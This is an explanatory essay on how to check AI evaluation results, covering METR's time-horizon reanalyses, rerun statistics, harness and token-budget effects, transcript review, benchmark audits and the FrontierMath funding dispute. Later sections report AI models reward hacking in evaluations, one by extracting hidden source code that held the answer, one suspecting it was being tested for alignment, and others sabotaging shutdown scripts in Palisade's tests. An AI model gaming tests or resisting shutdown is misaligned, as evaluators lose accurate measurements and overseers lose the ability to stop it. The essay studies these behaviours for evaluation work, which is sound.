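Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon when METR published its March note, so the choice of analysis affected it most. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not establish the length at which the model stopped succeeding. Alexander Barry, the note's listed author, refitted the model's results in many ways, and the table gives the main ones. The shared-slope and Weibull figures are approximate because they are worked back from percentages in the note.

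| Analysis | 50% time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Published method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Weibull curve | about 11 h 10 min | –7% |
| Same slope for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min | –30% |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h | –25% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | –40% |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | –10 to –15% |
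| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | –36% |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | –55% |

Barry tried 11 other ways of drawing the curve, mainly because the standard method gives so much weight to failures on easy tasks. If an AI model fails a task on which the curve gives it a 99.9% chance of success, that failure counts about ten times as heavily as one on a task with a 50% chance. AI models do sometimes fail trivial tasks, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon.

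As a result, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and tested its predictions on the missing family. Giving every AI model the same slope produced the best predictions, which is a good reason to take the figure of about 8 hours 20 minutes seriously. The result is not conclusive, because several other methods, including METR's standard one, predicted nearly as well. The test also covers tasks of all lengths, while the curves differ most on the longest tasks, where there are few results to test them on.

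The large drop on private tasks comes from very few problems, so the number of tasks removed is a poor guide to the effect of removing them. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's authors gave its rule of thumb for how much intervals widen when there are fewer tasks. By that rule, removing 34 of 228 tasks would widen an interval by only about 8%. But the 34 include all five RE-Bench problems, each rated at eight hours. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Those four account for most of the difference between 12 hours and 7.

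Barry also tested whether the longest tasks were inflating the result. He treated every task rated above eight hours as if it took exactly eight. Recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated times cannot explain the long horizons.

Measurement noise is harder to deal with because nobody can remove it from the human times. Barry used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). He estimated how much random error the times contained, added more, and refitted the curve to 200 altered datasets at each level of extra noise. Adding an amount of error equal to his estimate raised Opus 4.6's horizon by a little over half on average. He then extrapolated back to zero error, which gave an estimated horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes.

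That figure is very uncertain. In the simulations, adding the same amount of noise increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

#### Why the reductions cannot be added up

Barry got a horizon of 5 hours 36 minutes for Opus 4.6 when he used a shared slope, included only private tasks and adjusted for noise in one analysis. Separately, these changes lower the horizon by 30%, 40% and 36%. Adding those reductions would give a negative horizon, because they total more than 100%. Multiplying them is more sensible, but gives about 3 hours 10 minutes, well below Barry's result.

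The reductions overlap because the adjustments partly correct the same fault. Noise in the task lengths flattens the curve, and a shared slope already prevents much of that flattening. The noise adjustment therefore lowers the horizon by 36% with separate slopes but by only 6% with a shared slope. Capping long tasks and adjusting for noise also overlap, since both deal with tasks rated as longer than they are. Finding a combined effect therefore requires running the combined analysis.

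Most of the alternatives Barry tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models. Judging by the analysis alone, then, 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low. Barry reports that estimates from reasonable choices generally stay inside METR's confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that this is only modestly reassuring.

### Whether the intervals omit uncertainty in the human times

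METR has acknowledged that it calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact. The bootstrap uses the same human time for a task whenever it draws that task, so the intervals would be no wider if METR had guessed all the human times. Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer that the missing uncertainty would be enormous.

However, the intervals include more than he suggests. He describes the resampling as small changes, such as dropping or duplicating individual tasks, but a random draw of 80 families with replacement leaves out more than a third of them on average, and the code then resamples the tasks and attempts too. The intervals do cover the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty.

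Barry's noise analysis gives a rough idea of how much the omission matters. Adjusting for noise did not substantially change the 50% horizon for AI models before Opus 4.5, but it reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 by about a third, with a wide margin of error. Witkin's objection is therefore weak for 2024 models and much stronger for 2026 models, because noise distorts estimates most near the end of the task suite.

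The long-run trend holds up better. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor based on the spread of their human times and repeated this 10,000 times. METR described the effect on the results as minimal in its January post.

Part of the objection still holds. METR estimated noise as if every attempt were independent, but Witkin points out that the same people attempted several tasks. If someone is slow on all of them, averaging over tasks will not cancel the error. Korenblit also found more extreme human times than METR's noise model allows for. But his results changed little when he assumed much larger errors in the estimated task lengths.

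### What outsiders found in the same data

Gus Hamilton (2026) replaced METR's curve with one from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last. In his version, an AI agent risks making a fatal mistake throughout a task. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that this risk might stay constant as the task goes on. If it did, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it was between a sixth and a quarter, which suggests that the risk changes.

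Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to rise or fall. He found that the risk fell over the course of a task for every AI model and for METR's human participants, and fastest for the humans. Ord accepted the analysis as evidence against a constant risk. The interpretation is less certain than the fit because, as Hamilton notes, longer tasks in METR's data are also harder, so the data cannot separate the risk of working for longer from the difficulty of the problem.

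The Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and METR's logistic curve for the other seven. The two almost agree for success rates between 20% and 80%, but at very high success rates the Weibull horizons are 10 to 100 times shorter. Hamilton calculates that it could take more than 10,000–20,000 easy tasks to tell which curve is right at those high rates, and METR has 228 tasks in all. METR similarly estimated in its January post that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no marking errors. Any 99% horizon calculated from the present data therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve, with no measurements to support it.

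Hamilton credited METR with making his work possible by releasing the data, and said he would probably have done the same analysis in METR's place. METR included his curve in its March tests.

#### Does the logistic curve create the trend?

*How to game the METR plot* makes a more serious accusation, that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from the logistic curve. The post calculates horizons from each AI model's overall accuracy alone, with a fixed slope of 0.7, and still gets an exponential trend. It also points to an awkward fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours.

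A METR employee replied in the comments by fitting straight lines instead of the logistic curves. The trend was still exponential, though some of the lines fitted badly. A reader then estimated success at each task length mainly from results on tasks of similar length, without fitting one formula to the whole curve. This produced a similar trend and somewhat wider intervals. The critic then wrote that they were coming to think the logistic curve did not matter.

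The METR employee had a simpler explanation for the trend. The tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, and AI models' scores on them rise at a steady rate, so each extra step in score multiplies the horizon. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the date of each improvement still matters, because the line would flatten if models stopped solving new tasks.

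This resolves the complaint about the curve, but it makes the human times even more important. According to one commenter, Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the tasks and GPT-5 scored 70%, and METR's method turns that five-point gap into a horizon about twice as long for Opus 4.5. Whether Opus 4.5 is twice as capable in any useful sense depends on what the human times measure, and fitting a new curve cannot settle that.

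#### The dispute over 80% horizons

The LessWrong reanalyst used a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. In such a model, "80% success" can refer either to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random from all those of that length. The second meaning gives a much shorter horizon, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, and the reanalysis gave 21 minutes for a typical task and less than one minute for a random task. The reanalyst concluded that METR was overstating 80% horizons roughly tenfold.

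METR's side replied that its curve already reflects the mixture of easy and hard tasks, because it fits all attempts at tasks of a given length together. The reanalyst withdrew the claim that METR had measured typical tasks, but did not accept that METR's figure was equivalent to the figure for random tasks. The statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalyst had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty.

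METR's March note includes one method of Barry's that follows the observed success rates closely without assuming an overall shape. It gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, near the logistic figure. The reanalysis gave only about five minutes on a random task, for a model that was probably Opus 4.5. The models differ, but a gap that large is hard to explain by a single release. METR's figure looks closer to the truth for its own tasks, but the two careful analyses still differ far more in their 80% horizons than in their 50% horizons.

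### Telling a fragile result from a robust one

A result is robust if it holds under the changes that a reasonable analyst might make. The long-run trend is fairly robust. METR's original suite gives a doubling time of 196 days. The newer suite gives almost exactly the same figure when METR adds the original results for the oldest models, and the trend stays exponential when outsiders use a different curve. These analyses share much of their data, so their agreement shows mainly that the calculation is sound.

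The recent acceleration is less certain. Changing the task suite reduced the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Both estimates are well below 196 days, which supports the claim that progress sped up but leaves the exact rate uncertain. Korenblit found a bend in the trend in early 2024 and called the evidence for it "a lean, not a clear win".

Forecasts vary more, because several kinds of trend fit the same past data. The LessWrong reanalysis found that steady exponential growth and three other shapes fitted the version 1.1 data about equally well. Steady growth reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and an accelerating trend reaches it in November 2027. For a 125-year horizon, the two forecasts are more than two and a half years apart. METR prefers the exponential, which fitted its 2019–2025 data better than the linear and hyperbolic trends it tried.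 A METR researcher suggested that the older AI models would be evidence against some of the other shapes, but when the reanalyst added them, all four shapes still fitted about equally well.

The acceptable amount of variation depends on the claim. A 30% error hardly affects the statement that horizons have doubled many times since 2019. But it would matter a great deal to a safety rule that applied only to models with horizons above ten hours, because Opus 4.6 is above that line in METR's published analysis and below it in several others. Checkers should ask whether any defensible analysis would change the decision that depends on the number.

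It also helps to check how much the result changes when the most influential tasks are removed, as with the RE-Bench problems, and whether it lies beyond the range of the data. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, an outside reanalysis that measures AI models against the success rates of METR's human participants, is an extreme example. The horizon in its title is more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same method would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes. The predicted date at which AI matches people is much less sensitive to this assumption, moving from early to late 2026.

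An estimate that changes with the choice of method or tasks can still be worth publishing if its range is published too. For Opus 4.6, a fair summary would be that METR's published method gives about 12 hours, that most of the alternatives in its March note give between 5 and 12 hours, and that a different set of tasks could move the result further in either direction.

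## Running the tests again and inspecting tasks and transcripts

Anyone reanalysing the results has to accept the recorded successes and failures. Checking those records requires running the tests again, reading the transcripts or examining the test problems.

### Designing a rerun

A rerun can check a published number only if it uses the same model version, harness, budget and scoring as the original evaluation.

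A product name is not enough to identify a model version. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview twice. The second test was of a newer version with the same name, and that version became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

The company that serves the model can also affect the results, because some providers run the same model with a shorter memory or less precise arithmetic. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends recording the provider, the model version, the exact version of the code and all the settings. It also suggests comparing a small first run with published scores, to catch a badly served model before paying for the full test. The guide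 mainly covers simpler tests than METR's, but says many of its practices also apply to agents.

The budget limits how much work a model may do, and is usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. If the original report does not give the budget, the checker should ask for it, since a different budget can change the score by more than most errors would. The checker should also use the original marking code. A checker who has to adjust the prompts should do so on a separate set of tasks. The International Network calls tuning on the final test set one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

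One run per item is rarely enough. A model's answers vary between runs even at "temperature zero", which is supposed to make it choose the most likely answer every time. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, warns that one model's results can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. METR runs each task six times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports using five runs, partly because repeated runs distinguish a model that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably.

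Before starting, the checker should write down what difference would count as a failure to replicate. Otherwise they can call a five-point gap trivial or damning, whichever suits them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also tests its procedure in a way worth copying. It compares a model with itself, where the method should find no difference, and runs comparisons with a known difference, which the method should detect.

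### Is 52% a failure to replicate 60%?

Suppose an organisation reports that a model solved 60% of 200 items, and a rerun finds 52% of 200. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200) ≈ 0.0495

The z-value is the difference divided by its standard error, here 0.08/0.0495, or about 1.6. This is below the conventional threshold of 1.96 for a statistically significant difference. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

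That does not show that the two results agree. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about –2 to 18 points, which is consistent with no drop or a very serious one. With 200 items in each test, this method would detect a true eight-point drop less than 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 600 items in each test.

The calculation treats the two tests as unrelated samples. If both used the same items, comparing them item by item is sharper. Items that the model solved both times, or failed both times, tell the checker nothing about a change. Only the others count:

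z = (lost – gained)/√(lost + gained)

"Lost" is the number of items solved only in the original test, and "gained" the number solved only in the rerun. A fall from 60% to 52% is a net loss of 16 items out of 200, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many items changed:

| Lost | Gained | z |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 42 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 24 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.3 |

The top row shows roughly what would happen if success in one test were unrelated to success in the other. In practice, items that are hard in one test tend to be hard in the other, so fewer results change and the same eight-point drop is stronger evidence. Miller recommends this kind of comparison in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), but it is possible only if the original organisation publishes its results for each item.

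Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Ten questions about the same program are not, because a model that misunderstands the program may fail all ten. Repeated runs of one item are not independent either. Miller gives formulas for grouped items, and *evalci* reports that the corrected standard error can be more than three times the naive one. If the true standard error in the example were twice the calculated one, the z-value would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

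### Accuracy on these items and on items of this kind

The right margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a fixed set of items, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the items of that kind that someone could have written.

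Suppose a model always solves 100 of 200 items, never solves 60, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 40. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, and the only uncertainty comes from those 40 items. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with one run per item and 0.7 with five.

For generalized accuracy, the choice of items adds uncertainty, because a different set of 200 items might have been easier or harder. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with one run and 3.2 with five. Since extra runs barely reduce it, the evaluator needs more items.

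A rerun on the same items measures benchmark accuracy. For this model, the scores from two single-run tests would differ by more than about 4.4 points only one time in 20, so an eight-point drop would be good evidence that something had changed. A rerun on new items measures generalized accuracy, where the same drop would be much less surprising. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

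Keller and colleagues also tried a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each item and the ability of each AI model. Across three benchmarks and 22 AI models, this method gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy. But it relies on more assumptions, so a checker who uses it should also report the simple average.

### How far the setup alone moves a result

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games, and the score depends partly on how few actions the model needs compared with people. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation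 so the model can continue it.

Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, but that difference accounts for little of the gap. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result.

ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests a model with the memory features its developer designed for it. Someone who reran the test with OpenAI's features and got 99% would therefore not have refuted the 62.7%. The bigger problem is comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6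 Sol scored with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already complained about the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), for which two of its staff reran the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation got too long. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it recommends settings from its own product. But ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way, so OpenAI's report is not the only evidence for the effect.

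A larger token budget can matter as much as a better harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

The institute found the same pattern on smaller cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is affordable once but adds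 up over hundreds of tasks and several repeats.

Low token budgets bias estimates of time horizons downward. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated cyber horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and the earlier study noted that METR's results suggest a similar plateau on some software tasks.

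A checker should use the original setup to test the published number. A stronger setup can test the broader claim that a model cannot do something, since even one success with a better harness can refute it. The checker should report the two results separately.

### Reading the transcripts

A score shows only that the marking code accepted an answer. Someone has to read the transcript to find out how the model reached that answer.

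According to OpenAI, METR's test of GPT-5.4 first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers identified the successes that came from reward hacking. A rerun with the same marking code but no human review would probably have produced the wrong figure again.

#### Choosing what to read

Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, so it matters which ones are chosen. A random sample gives an estimate of how common a problem is. If a reader checks 50 randomly chosen successes and finds no cheating, the true rate of cheating among successes could still be as high as about 6%.

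The reader should also check all the successes that most influence the result, which in a time-horizon study are those on the longest tasks. METR's 2024 guidelines list other warning signs, such as success on tasks that should be far too hard, or scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on six attempts at the same ten-point task. Such a spread can mean that the instructions are ambiguous, the software sometimes crashes, or a lucky guess earns a high mark.

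Transcripts of failed runs also need reading, because a model may fail when a tool breaks, when it refuses on safety grounds, or when the harness cuts off its instructions. In the same guidelines, METR calls these failures "spurious" and tells evaluators to fix them or run the task again. An outside reviewer can check that each remaining failure has a written explanation. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tried out in a full evaluation, but separating spurious failures from real ones is useful to anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability.

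Many organisations use a language model to search transcripts for cheating. The International Network advises checking the model's results against human judgements on a representative sample. That sample has to include transcripts the model did not flag, because otherwise the reviewers will find its false alarms but none of the cases it missed.

#### Settling disputed successes

Two people should read each sampled transcript independently, without knowing how their verdict would affect the headline result. They should record how often they agree, and a third reader can settle disagreements. All three need a written definition of cheating before they start. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected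 answer.

Even after the readers agree, they have to decide how to score the run. METR tried three rules for GPT-5.6 Sol:

- Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

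None of the rules is neutral. Counting a run as a failure because the model took a shortcut can understate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success treats the ability to find a bug as the ability to do the work. Discarding such runs removed all the data here for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is reasonable when the main test has failed, but the conclusion then depends on evidence other than the time horizon. A list of the disputed runs for each task would let outsiders apply their own rule to them.

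Transcripts can also give reason to doubt a reassuring score. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model kept answering correctly, so it did not seem to be underperforming on purpose. But Apollo found clear signs in 52% of the transcripts that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition.

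### Checking the test items

Models sometimes fail tasks because the test is faulty. The answer key may be wrong, a necessary file may be missing, or the marking code may require a detail that the instructions don't mention. Other faults help the model, for example when the test environment contains the solution.

Statistics can help identify which questions to inspect. NIST's method estimates how hard each question was for the tested models. If nearly all strong models fail a question, that is a reason to read it, but not proof that it is flawed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, these estimates had little connection with the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Either the labels were wrong or AI models and people find different questions hard.

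Published audits of well-known test sets have found high error rates, but the rates are not comparable, because the checkers chose their items differently:

| Test set | Who checked | Items covered | Share faulty | Checker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Epoch AI, 2026 | The whole set | 42% | Epoch AI makes the test, so errors reflect on its own work |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | OpenAI, 2026 | 138 problems that models often failed | At least 59.4% | OpenAI sells coding models and helped create the set |
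| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | FutureHouse, 2025 | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | About 29% | FutureHouse builds AI tools for science and used one in the check |

The SWE-bench Verified figure is the easiest to misquote. OpenAI examined only 138 of the 500 problems (27.6%), chosen because models kept failing them. About 82 of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. If all the other problems were sound, 16% of the whole set would be faulty. The true share could be higher, but nobody can calculate it from a sample chosen this way. Examining problems that models fail is a good way to find faults that lower scores, but it will tend to miss loopholes that raise scores, because those are among the problems that models pass.

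High scores can be suspicious on a set with many such faults. If 16% of the tests reject correct solutions, a model that scores 95% must have passed many of the faulty tests, perhaps because it was trained on the expected solutions. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set, but that set needs the same inspection before anyone relies on it.

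For Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse looked for published research that contradicted the official answers. This is a demanding check, but papers also contradict one another, so a conflict does not always mean the official answer is wrong. The exam's organisers then commissioned a review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. That is lower than FutureHouse's figure but still large enough to affect comparisons between leading models.

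Faulty items can distort some measurements more than others. The Princeton researchers used τ-bench, a customer service test, to study whether agents know when they are likely to fail. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all of the same agents scored better on self-knowledge.

An audit should report how many items it examined, how it chose them and how many reviewers agreed on each fault. The organisation should then publish every model's score with and without the faulty items. If the ranking stays the same, the errors matter much less than the percentage of faulty items suggests.

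### Testing the claim on new material

Rerunning the same tasks cannot show whether a result holds for other tasks. METR claims that time horizons are growing exponentially, and the best evidence on this from other tasks comes from cybersecurity, where other researchers have used new tasks and new figures for how long humans take to complete them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long each of its cyber tasks would take an expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it calculated that models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI says it is unclear whether they represent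 a new, faster trend.

Two smaller efforts applied METR's approach to other cyber tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports results from five existing benchmarks, with only one attempt at each task. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

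| Analysis | Material | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Its own cyber tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Peters | Five cyber benchmarks | Up to June 2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber tasks | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber tasks | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI's fit of METR's data | METR's software tasks | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

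The last row is a reanalysis. The institute fitted its own trend to METR's 80% horizons, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview, and found that adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time to 4 months. This shows that METR's data support a fast recent trend when another organisation analyses them, but it doesn't test whether METR's human times are right.

The cyber results are more independent, since an error in METR's tasks or human times would not affect them. They support the claim of rapid growth, and the Lyptus figures also support the claim that growth sped up after 2024. They do not support METR's horizon lengths. Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6, with a budget of two million tokens, had a 50% chance of completing cyber tasks that take people about three hours. METR's equivalent figure for the same model on METR's tasks was about 12 hours. The skills and budgets differ, so both figures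 could be correct.

All these studies also share METR's basic assumption that human working time is a good measure of difficulty, so if that assumption is wrong, they could all be wrong.

The institute discloses how close its tests are to their limit. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. The institute keeps the budget low because the models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The low budget makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

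The low token budget also affects the trend. When the institute repeated the analysis for models from the past year with 50 million tokens, the trend was about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Dropping any single model from the February analysis kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The budget is therefore a bigger concern than one unusual model when testing such a trend.

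### When the claim is about behaviour

Claims about what a model tends to do are especially sensitive to how the test's instructions are worded. In a 2025 dispute over shutdown tests, for example, the second team kept the test but changed the instructions.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Palisade recorded whether the model interfered with the shutdown script so that it could continue. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was.

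Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested another explanation: that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. They read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's test and found that the model treated solving the problems as its main goal. When they told models that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini stopped interfering with it.

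Both teams had an interest in the outcome. Palisade warns the public about the risks of AI, and the DeepMind researchers work for a company whose model was tested. But their experiments are largely compatible. Gemini 2.5 Pro also interfered with the shutdown in the DeepMind researchers' version until they clarified the instructions. They challenged Palisade's explanation of the behaviour, but did not show that Palisade had misreported its runs.

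Palisade then varied the instructions itself and agreed, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), that their clarity matters, as does their position in the prompt. It also reported that several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown despite instructions not to interfere, up to 97% of the time in some conditions. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the original result, but probably not all the behaviour Palisade observed later. Neither set of experiments establishes that a model wants to survive, since a model that prioritised finishing its task would behave the same way.

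Anyone rerunning a behavioural test should start with the original wording, to see whether the behaviour occurs. They should then try several other wordings that a reasonable person would read the same way, and report each result separately, because an average could hide that one ambiguous sentence caused the behaviour. The same caution applies to cheating rates, which METR believes can depend on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

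### What a mismatch proves

If a rerun gives a clearly different result, something differed between the two tests, but the first organisation did not necessarily make a mistake. For example, METR's switch to a different software platform changed some models' time horizons even though the tasks stayed the same.

The checker can narrow down why the scores differ by changing one part at a time. If the original transcripts are available, the easiest test is to mark them with the checker's own code. A different score suggests that the marking is the cause. If the marks agree, the next step is to run the original harness with the checker's access to the model, which tests whether the harness caused the difference. If a gap remains, the probable causes are a changed model, a provider that serves it badly, or chance. If the developer has withdrawn the original version of the model, the cause may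 stay unknown.

A mismatch is the strongest evidence against the original claim when the checker can point to a specific fault, such as a wrong answer key or a transcript in which the model copied the solution. A mismatch also counts heavily if the original organisation said its result would hold in other setups and the result does not. If the checker sends the organisation the transcripts before publication, the organisation can look for errors in its own work and in the checker's.

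Matching results can also both be wrong. A model that has memorised the answers will get the same inflated score each time, and a broken task will reject the same correct solution in both tests.

The checker's conclusion should reflect how small a difference the rerun could have detected. In the example of 60% and 52%, with no item-by-item results, the checker could say that the rerun scored eight points lower but was too small to distinguish a real drop from chance. Saying that the result "failed to replicate", or that the rerun confirmed it, would claim too much.

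## Checking funding, contracts and confidential evidence

An outsider can rerun a test to check whether a score can be reproduced, but the rerun won't show who paid for the test, who had the answers beforehand, or what the evaluator agreed to leave out of the report. To find this out, they have to ask for contracts, details of staff interests and unpublished files, or find someone trustworthy who has seen them.

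### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, its set of advanced mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed and signed confidentiality agreements. To keep the answers from leaking, Epoch told them not to email the problems or work on them in online editors. Many people concluded that no AI company had the problems.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and paid for the 300 core problems in FrontierMath. OpenAI owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. An outside checker who wanted to inspect the problems therefore needed the consent of a company whose models were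 tested on them.

The contract also barred Epoch from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement, but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model on 20 December 2024, which claimed a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch then announced the partnership and added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support", but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. This became public in early 2025, after contributors and other researchers had complained.

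The secrecy clause only partly explains why Epoch AI did not tell all contributors about the sponsor. Epoch AI acknowledges that the contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told only some of them, without naming the company. Many mathematicians therefore could not take the sponsor into account when deciding whether to contribute, and some critics thought that some of those who wrote problems would have refused if they had known.

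#### The held-out set

When the criticism began, an Epoch AI staff member said that a set of problems OpenAI had not seen allowed Epoch to verify the scores independently. But at about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing that set and had not yet verified o3's 25% score. Epoch later confirmed that it was "finalizing" 50 such problems, so nobody could have used them to check the score when OpenAI announced it.

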